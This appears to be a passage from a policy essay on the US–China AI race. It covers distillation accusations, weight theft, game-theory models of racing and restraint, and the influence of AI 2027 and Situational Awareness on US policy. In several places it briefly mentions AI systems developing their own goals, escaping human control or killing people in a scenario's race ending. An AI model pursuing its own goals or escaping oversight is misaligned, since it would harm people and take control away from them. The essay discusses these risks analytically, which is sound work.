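Public plans could conceal a secret one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that China and the United States have not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. There are small signs of such caution, including reports that China has warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or be detained. But milestones that extend to 2035 are hard to reconcile with a belief that the contest will be over in two or three years.

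### Signs of change in 2026

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), recorded in June, that China was "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that its leaders see AI as a transformative technology, like computers or the internet, but do not organise their policy around AGI. In September, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) similarly described officials intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms they could monitor and steer.

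Chan's fellow guest, the former White House official R. David Edelman, agreed that "race" was too simple a word, but he thought competition was more deeply built into China's politics and economy than America's. In his view, Americans more often used the race to justify policies after the fact. If he is right, the race is not purely an American invention, even if Americans talk about it more.

Chinese companies have also moved closer to the ideas in the scenarios. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI, which is supposed to set off an intelligence explosion. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very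 plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

That same month *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals of its own during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Some readers took this as the journal's view, not a change of policy. Still, the article shows that the central idea of *AI 2027* has reached the Party's publications, at least as a danger. The article did not call for slowing down, and leaders who take the idea seriously might want either to prevent an intelligence explosion or to have one first.

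### Unwilling, or short of chips?

China may be holding back partly because it has no choice. Graylin says it is building AI infrastructure on only a fraction of the American scale. Chips are a bigger problem than electricity. Graylin puts China's domestic chips one to two generations behind the most advanced Western ones, while Edelman noted in the podcast that China has more spare grid capacity than the United States and is adding more.

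Chan told Brookings that export controls were slowing Chinese labs and making it harder for them to train models on the American scale. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that Chinese labs, with fewer advanced chips and less money, would be unwise to bet everything on scale, but that spreading AI through industry suits the country's strengths.

The chip shortage makes the evidence about China's intentions less reassuring. A country that wanted to race but lacked the chips would also talk about applications and efficiency, and its priorities might change once its own chip factories improved. The shortage also gives China a stronger motive to copy American AI, because training a leading model from scratch is the step that the shortage limits most.

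### Trade secrets and distillation

At least one theft of AI trade secrets has led to a conviction. According to the US Department of Justice, a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign state, so the verdict does not establish that Chinese intelligence recruited him. Ding stole know-how about the machines that train and run AI, not a model's weights.

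The accusations of distillation are on a far larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies allegedly used Claude's answers to improve their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on access from China. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but it objects to competitors using false accounts to distill Claude.

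In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry used distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" before others could climb it.

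Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reported that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and adds that Anthropic separately named seven Chinese labs. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, more than nine times the total it gave in February for three companies combined. The alleged methods included using stolen credit cards and buying users' conversations from resellers. Later that month, according to Ruberry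 (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Beijing, meanwhile, threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they can also see how people use their models, and the US government has now made similar accusations. It is reasonable to believe that several Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. However, EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

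Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. He says that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that nearly all labs distil one another's models. He argues that American companies catch Chinese ones more easily because the leading American models run on their owners' computers, while anyone can download most Chinese models and use them unseen. He gives the example of Cursor, an American company that presented a coding model as its own when it had adapted one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The comparison is imperfect, because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to use. His figure for published papers makes it likely that Chinese labs can innovate, but it doesn't rule out copying.

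### Has anyone stolen the weights?

None of these accusations concerns weight theft, the event on which the plot of *AI 2027* depends. In distillation, the thief poses as a customer and queries a model that the public can use. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so a Chinese company could not have queried it even with thousands of false accounts. Distillation could therefore help China follow the models that American companies sell, but would be much less useful against one they kept secret.

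Another difference is that the accused are companies competing with one another, whereas in the scenario an intelligence service steals the model for a single national project. Anthropic worries that distilled abilities could end up in Chinese military and surveillance systems, but that concern is about what the state might later do with a company's model.

The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against weight theft so far. A company that already had a copy of Claude could query it freely on its own computers, so it would have little reason to pay for thousands of accounts and risk being caught. Chinese intelligence might still have a copy that it has not shared with these companies. A government that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim might too, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

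American security is imperfect. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted release, and that the company had accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. He does not blame China for either. Access to a model does not give someone its weights, and the tool's code is separate from the model behind it. But these lapses make it more plausible that a determined state could steal the weights.

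### The forecasts so far

*AI 2027* has China's leadership commit to racing for superintelligence in mid-2026, a date that has now passed. Competing companies still dominated Chinese AI in the first half of 2026, and no national project had visibly absorbed them. A delay would not prove the scenario wrong about the direction, and the November article in *Qiushi* shows how quickly official language can change. For now, though, the leadership's commitment to such a race is the weakest of the scenario's premises.

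*AI 2027*'s estimate of China's abilities has held up better. It assumed an American lead of about six months, and Edelman told Brookings that the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asked. The scenario also has good reason to suppose that people in China would take American AI without permission. The theft of Agent-2 is still a forecast, since the story places it in February 2027.

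Aschenbrenner predicted that secrets would leak to the CCP by June 2026. This is harder to check, because a secret passed on in conversation may leave no trace. China's progress cannot settle the question either, because Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries.

A story in which Chinese companies copy American models therefore needs little defence. One in which Beijing stakes everything on superintelligence is harder to defend, because Chinese leaders do not appear to have decided to do that. They may yet do so, partly in response to what they think Washington is doing.

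## How could a story about theft make a race more likely?

A story about theft could make a race more likely only if officials believed it and changed what they did, and the rival government noticed the change and responded. Critics of the theft scenarios have suggested several ways this could happen. Other researchers have built simple models of the choice between racing and holding back, which show what a government would have to believe to choose racing. The models complicate the critics' case, because a government that fears theft may have less reason to race.

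### Whose survival is at stake?

The critics who accuse Aschenbrenner of securitising AI draw on a theory associated with the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. It holds that a warning about survival works only if the speaker has authority and the audience agrees. Drastic measures can then follow. Fear of terrorism led to mass surveillance and detention without trial, and Covid-19 led governments to confine people to their homes for months. The threat may be real, but the measures depend heavily on who or what people think needs protecting.

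A writer can describe superintelligence as a weapon that a rival might get first, which calls for secrecy and speed, or as a danger to everybody, which calls for mutual restraint. Governments would find it hard to pursue both approaches at once, because a government cannot easily discuss the flaws in its most advanced AI with a rival it is trying to keep secrets from.

The critics borrowed the distinction between national and common threats from Sears, who studied ten cases, from atomic weapons to the loss of biodiversity. The national view often prevailed. Plans in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control looked promising at first but failed because each government feared falling behind. But campaigns over the ozone hole, biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet) had at least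 some success.

Aschenbrenner's essay fits the national pattern closely. He uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Theft suits this framing because it has a foreign culprit and an American victim, while misaligned AI has no nationality. Fear of theft is a reason to keep Chinese safety researchers away from anything useful, even though anyone who fears misalignment has reason to hope those researchers succeed.

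*AI 2027* describes both a shared threat and a national one. Its race ending resembles the warnings about nuclear winter, since people in both countries die from the same mistake, but its theft chapter is about a Chinese attack on an American company. Sears's cases suggest that readers in government will find the national threat easier to act on. But he studied how governments handled whole issues over many years, and ten cases of that kind cannot show how officials will respond to one story.

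### From rhetoric to a rival's response

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. One of their concerns was that developers would cut corners. They also recognised that the talk partly reflected real changes, as research groups competed for scarce talent and countries such as China announced ambitious goals. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because officials may talk about a race after seeing signs of one, then act in ways that strengthen those signs.

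Talk of theft could lead to policies that make a race more likely. An official who thinks China is about to steal a decisive weapon could ask for more secrecy, a bigger budget and fewer rules for American companies. The new programmes would employ people whose jobs depend on the contest continuing. Officials in Beijing would see the programmes but not the private doubts behind them, and by then it would matter little whether the person who wrote the original story had changed his mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that groups with inside information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. But it also observes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd for a government intent on racing. This sequence is plausible, but it would take historical evidence to establish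 whether the theft scenarios have in fact changed policy.

Aschenbrenner knew that his essay might alert China. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about this, he acknowledged a difficult trade-off and said he hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read it. They probably did, but the essay could still alert Chinese leaders who never read it if American officials reorganised their policy around it. Governments often take their cues from similar governments, and Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that American officials knew something they didn't.

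Human gene editing shows that China does not automatically enter every race foreigners expect it to. Some Western supporters of genetic enhancement used to warn that China would soon produce superior children. But after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies and ethicists abroad objected, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No Western government had been treating embryos as a matter of national power, and if the United States had, Beijing might have seen the technology differently. The comparison with AI is loose, because enhanced children would take decades to become useful to a state, while AI is already useful to companies and armies.

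Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the case for racing depends heavily on China's response. Advocates have to believe that AI could give one country world dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that trying is the best policy even after other countries react. According to Mateusz, people usually debate only the last claim and take the others for granted. A project that makes sense for a country with no rivals may be a mistake if it draws in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out. And if AI turns out not to give anyone dominance, the United States and China could end up heavily armed and no safer, in something like the Cold War.

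Mateusz's main precedent is the Manhattan Project, which led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. But a rival that is already spying does not need a story to alert it to the technology, and Soviet spies were collecting the project's secrets during the war, well before Hiroshima revealed the weapon to everyone else.

China takes advanced AI more seriously now than when Aschenbrenner wrote, but American behaviour might still influence whether it decides to stake everything on superintelligence.

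### A worked example

A story could lead two governments into a race that neither wants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
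|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 1 |

Graylin compared the US and China to players in a stag hunt, which political scientists also call a trust dilemma. Both countries do best if both show restraint. A country that races alone gains a lead, but also faces the dangers of building powerful AI in a hurry. A country that holds back alone does worst, because its rival gets the lead. So a government should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race if it doesn't.

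Let *p* be the probability that American officials assign to Chinese restraint. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* to them, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/2.

Suppose the officials start with *p* at 0.6. Restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so they restrain. Then they read a convincing story in which China steals an American model and devotes all its resources to catching up, and *p* falls to 0.4. Restraint is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they race, even though China has not changed its behavior.

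If Chinese officials have the same payoffs, they will respond to an American race by racing too. Each country then gets a payoff of 1 instead of the possible 4, and the story looks like an accurate forecast. The story would work as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if officials were close to undecided. Those who started at 0.9 and fell to 0.7 would still restrain, and those who started at 0.3 would have raced anyway.

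### Why fear of theft can favour restraint

The calculation has left out theft. Suppose a country racing alone has its lead stolen with probability *t*, and is then no better off than if both had raced, so its payoff drops from 3 to 1. Racing alone is now worth 3 − 2*t* on average, and choosing to race is worth 1 + (2 − 2*t*)*p*. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1/(2 + 2*t*).

With an even chance of theft, *t* is 0.5 and the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The officials whose trust in China had fallen to 0.4 should now choose restraint, because it is worth 1.6 to them and racing only 1.4. Accepting the dangers of a race makes less sense if a rival will copy what it produces.

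A theft story could therefore push officials either way, depending on which belief it changes more. If it leaves *p* at 0.4, restraint is the better choice whenever the chance of theft is above 25%. If *p* falls to 0.3, the chance of theft has to exceed two-thirds. If *p* falls below 0.25, restraint isn't the better choice even when theft is certain.

The prospect of theft also changes China's choice. If China holds back while America races, China normally gets 0, but a successful theft would let it catch up and get 1. If theft has an even chance of succeeding, China's threshold falls to 1/3 as well. A government confident that it can copy the leader has less need to race, which fits Harms's expectation that China would be content to follow slightly behind.

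This result is fragile. Readers who come to expect theft will probably also trust China less, because a government that steals from American laboratories seems unlikely to keep an agreement. The result also depends on theft hurting only a country that races. If Chinese agents were equally likely to steal from an America that held back, and this cut its payoff from 4 to 2, the threshold would return to exactly 1/2. Officials might also respond to the story by guarding their models better, as Aschenbrenner wants. That would lower *t* and make racing alone more attractive again, although better security might help diplomacy in other ways.

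A story can also change what officials think a lead is worth. If they come to believe that superintelligence would let America dominate the world safely, racing alone might be worth 5 to them instead of 3. Leaving theft aside, racing would then be worth 1 + 4*p* and restraint 4*p*, so racing would win however much they trusted China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's reason for dismissing an early treaty. But a 50% chance of having the lead stolen would reduce that 5 to an average of 3, and the choice would again depend on trust. Aschenbrenner's two main warnings, that superintelligence will be decisive and that China can steal it, therefore have opposite effects on the value of racing alone.

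### Would rational governments race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of those who favour racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then try to show that a race makes no sense even on those assumptions. A rival that saw superintelligence coming might attack the data centres to prevent it. The builders might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If they kept control, they would have enough power to end democracy at home.

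In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. (The table in their paper swaps the last two, but this contradicts the text and is probably a slip.) With these payoffs, a government should show restraint if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so the fall in trust from 0.6 to 0.4 would make no difference. The worse a race looks, the more alarming a story about China has to be to change the decision. This is a point in favour of *AI 2027*, whose race ending makes racing look about as bad as it could.

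Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government does build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own system would escape control, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. A story about Chinese theft might raise their estimate of China's chances, while a story about misaligned AI might raise their estimate of the risk of losing control. *AI 2027* contains both, and its effect on readers depends on which they find more convincing.

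Katzke and Futerman argue that spying puts a country racing to build superintelligence in a difficult position. If spies can get in, the American project helps its rivals keep up, but if security keeps them out, the rivals may decide that only an attack can stop the project. Strict security might also put off talented researchers and concentrate the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy. The United States could escape this problem if China hadn't grasped what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, though the data centres and their power supplies would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back from attacking because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

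This reasoning depends heavily on governments being well informed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which argues its case without a formal model, is less sure that they are. It expects many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. That would make them careless about losing control, but also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A vivid scenario might make governments more careful with their own AI, but also more afraid of AI built elsewhere.

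The same paper notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. It also mentions the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. In principle, that should make a race less tempting and a rival's lead less frightening. But according to the paper, even mistaken fears of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis.

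Fear of theft can also hinder the inspections that would build trust. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued that arms control is so rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. A government that has just read about a theft is likely to see inspectors as potential spies. If it turns them away, neither side can confirm that the other is showing restraint, and *p* stays low.

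Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because such a project would stand out from ordinary AI work and a country could keep it separate from its military computers. They concede that the problem would be harder to manage if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, assume that the race has already begun. The teams in their model can't stop or sign an agreement, and each chooses only how careful to be. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster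 is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, when differences in ability can count for up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions, the paper's formulas give zero risk of disaster if neither team knows any team's ability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own ability and 42% if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to 19% and 23%. But when enmity is low and ability counts for little, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own ability.

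The model doesn't include theft, but it is easy to add. When both teams know everything, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%. If the rival steals enough to cut the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. This is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's argument about safety margins, and roughly what happens to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. A false report of a theft should raise the risk by the same amount, as long as the leader believes it.

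Stories can also affect enmity. Aschenbrenner warns that a Chinese victory could mean permanent dictatorship, and a reader who agrees may consider that nearly as bad as disaster. In the model, such a reader would accept nearly any risk to win.

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which matters if the teams need to reach an agreement. Their model leaves out this effect because it doesn't allow agreements, so it doesn't show that governments should know as little as possible about each other.

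### Can racers stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a newer model of when two competing firms decide to permanently stop improving a dangerous technology. Each firm earns more by being ahead, but every advance by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

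If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The race still lasts longer than it might, until the point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to give up. If firms are slow enough to see what their rivals do, they may never stop, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long before the other responded.

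Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

In these terms, a theft scenario does harm if it convinces readers that the rival will never stop. Taken literally, *AI 2027* should not convince American readers of this, since its Chinese leader offers to pause. Chinese readers have more reason to be discouraged, because the United States won't stop in this story.

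Faster news about a rival does not always help in this model. It gives a firm more reason to stop first, since the rival will find out sooner, but it also gives each firm more reason to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. In one of the paper's examples, the technology is so dangerous that firms can be willing to stop even with little trust, and each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The two can still stop together on an agreed date if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If news is faster than that, each prefers to wait and check, and the plan fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units.

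In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Clark took the paper to mean that a slowdown would require AI companies to share information and others to have tools for checking it. He compared this to nuclear arms control. The lesson is sound if the checks are fast enough. But in the example, moderately fast monitoring is worse than slow monitoring, so a partly built inspection system could leave the two sides waiting for each other.

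*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, allows firms to slow down and speed up again. The danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady pace. If the danger is slight, only racing can last. If it is severe, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can keep to a safe pace. In between, either can last, and a widely shared story about what the rival will do could matter most in this range. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but never quite rules out a race.

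Restraint becomes harder in this version if firms can hide new AI models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. OpenBrain hides its models this way. A Chinese spy who only reported what OpenBrain was doing would let China react sooner, which might make restraint easier to sustain. The model does not cover a spy who also steals the weights.

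## Have these stories made policy more hawkish?

There is good evidence that people in and around the US government read these stories, but much weaker evidence that the reading changed what the government did. The Vice President has read *AI 2027*, and Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka has shared *Situational Awareness* online. American AI policy also grew more competitive in the years when the two texts appeared, but the government already had several other reasons to move in that direction. For the stories to have changed policy, they would have to have made readers want something new, and the government would have to have acted for that reason.

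### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

Six weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for his New York Times podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month he interviewed Vance, who hadn't listened to the Kokotajlo episode but told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (near the end of Metacast's machine transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance didn't name the paper, but Axios' *First look* reports that he had read *AI 2027*.

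Douthat mentioned the arms race when he asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). He hoped that the Church under the new pope, Leo XIV, would offer the moral leadership on AI that the American government was not equipped to provide.

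Gyges took this answer as proof that the scenario had failed, since Vance thought of China as soon as he heard the word "pause". A more hopeful reading is that Vance treated a pause as a real option and raised the sensible difficulty of knowing whether China was pausing too. His words fit both readings, so it helps to compare them with his earlier statements.

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In the same speech, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes, he warned that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. The published scenario was therefore not the source of his worries about theft and regulation, though it might have strengthened them.

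Vance does not seem to have accepted the scenario's main forecast either. Someone convinced by *AI 2027* would have expected AI to take over AI research within about two years. Earlier in the Rome interview, Vance predicted that AI would affect work roughly as cash machines had affected banks, which he said now employ more tellers than they did when the machines arrived. He imagined truck drivers sleeping and earning more. He agreed with Douthat that this implied slower change than other forecasts did. He was more troubled by teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and by the possible collapse of cybersecurity.

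Even Vance's fear of Chinese-controlled AI doesn't come from the plot. In one ending the AIs kill Americans and Chinese alike, and in the other the Chinese government falls. His fear is much closer to Aschenbrenner's warning about a permanent dictatorship, which was also a common worry in Washington by then.

By September 2026 Vance was less hesitant. He called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China. This is roughly the position he took in Paris, though more open to rules. The only public sign that *AI 2027* may have influenced him is the uncertainty he expressed in Rome.

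One famous reader's reaction cannot show how the scenario affects people in general. A better test would be a survey experiment that randomly assigns people to read the theft chapter, the race ending or an unrelated text, then asks everyone about regulation, a pause and a deal with China. This would separate the story's effect from readers' existing opinions. Researchers would still learn little about officials, who hear the same arguments from many other people and have to answer to colleagues and voters.

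### *Situational Awareness* and the Manhattan Project

Ivanka Trump reshared Aschenbrenner's essay on 25 September 2024. She held no office and her father was then a candidate for president, so her post shows only that the essay had reached people close to the next administration. Two days later, Brakel (2024) wrote in *Panda vs. Eagle* that the essay had taken the small world of AI policy by storm.

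The essay's opponents also used the attention it received. Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, argued for cooperation with China. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner himself regarded the control of superhuman AI as an unsolved problem, and said that a race that might kill everyone was a poor way to protect America. Like Katzke and Futerman, he also thought a race might provoke a pre-emptive attack, from Russia as well as China.

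In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Of the official proposals, this one most resembles Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which had predicted five months earlier that the government would take control of AGI development by 2028. The essay could have influenced the commission, but *AI 2027* can't have, because it came out almost five months after the commission's proposal.

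But timing and resemblance are weak evidence, because the comparison was much older than the essay. Altman had already used it in his 2017 warning about China. The commissioners could also have picked up the idea from industry. According to Transformer, the commissioner Jacob Helberg has been an adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir. Karp has argued that either America will own AI or its adversaries will. None of this proves where the recommendation came from, and the commission's own report doesn't help much. Lovely found that it barely mentions AGI except to recommend building it.

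Aschenbrenner's clearest success has been in finance. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund named after it, which manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the industries that would profit from the build-out he had called for.

### The race story before the scenarios

Washington was worried about an AI race years before Aschenbrenner wrote about one. Transformer traces the worry to 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the contest as at least as important as the space race.

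Companies found the idea commercially useful, though they may also have fully believed their warnings about China. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook about the misuse of its users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

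The US government had adopted much of the argument by 2021. That year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. This was the period's most consequential hawkish step, and it came 20 months before *Situational Awareness*.

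Biden's officials and Aschenbrenner also drew on some of the same ideas. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people around the administration increasingly believed that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. WIRED traced the work on export controls to a small group of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, paid for much of the research and many of the fellowships that brought such ideas into government. A policy may therefore resemble *Situational Awareness* because Aschenbrenner and the policy's drafters had learned from the same people.

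DeepSeek provided another reason for alarm when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. Trump took office that day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But R1's success could hardly have been the reason for a decision Trump made on the day of its release. Sacks was using a Chinese achievement to defend a policy the government had already chosen, and officials could use a theft story in the same way.

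The dates alone rule out some claims about influence.

| Decision | Date | Could *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) have contributed? | Could *AI 2027* (April 2025) have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping controls on chip exports | October 2022 | No | No |
| Commission's call for a Manhattan Project | November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order | January 2025 | Yes | No |
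| House vote for a ten-year ban on state AI rules | May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Trump's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means only that the text came first. The May vote has an obvious older source. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and the campaign's website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of the federal ban reused that argument.

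The Action Plan made winning the race its main goal, but some of Trump's advisers did not believe in the kind of race the scenarios describe, in which a stolen model might decide the outcome. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology. These views help explain why the administration relaxed its controls on chip sales to China, the opposite of what a reader of *Situational Awareness* would want.

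### Does race talk lead to deregulation?

"Hawkish" policy can mean measures against China, such as export controls, or freeing American companies from rules so that they can move faster. Legal scholars have concentrated on the second. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions.

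Abiri disputes three claims. The first is that going faster produces a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. The second is that regulation slows companies down a great deal. He cites research on environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and reports from companies that clear rules make their work easier. The third is that a country is safer with a large lead and few safeguards than with a smaller lead and more safeguards. Abiri thinks the reverse, because weak rules would leave the country exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to AI-designed biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. If every country accepts these claims, he argues, all of them end up less safe, an outcome he calls mutually assured deregulation.

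The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, criticize the metaphor of a race. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but competition in AI has no such finish line. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it, and they think politicians who want that should admit it. They also argue that racing helps the rival, because the faster America goes, the sooner China will have something similar. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Spies would shorten the delay further.

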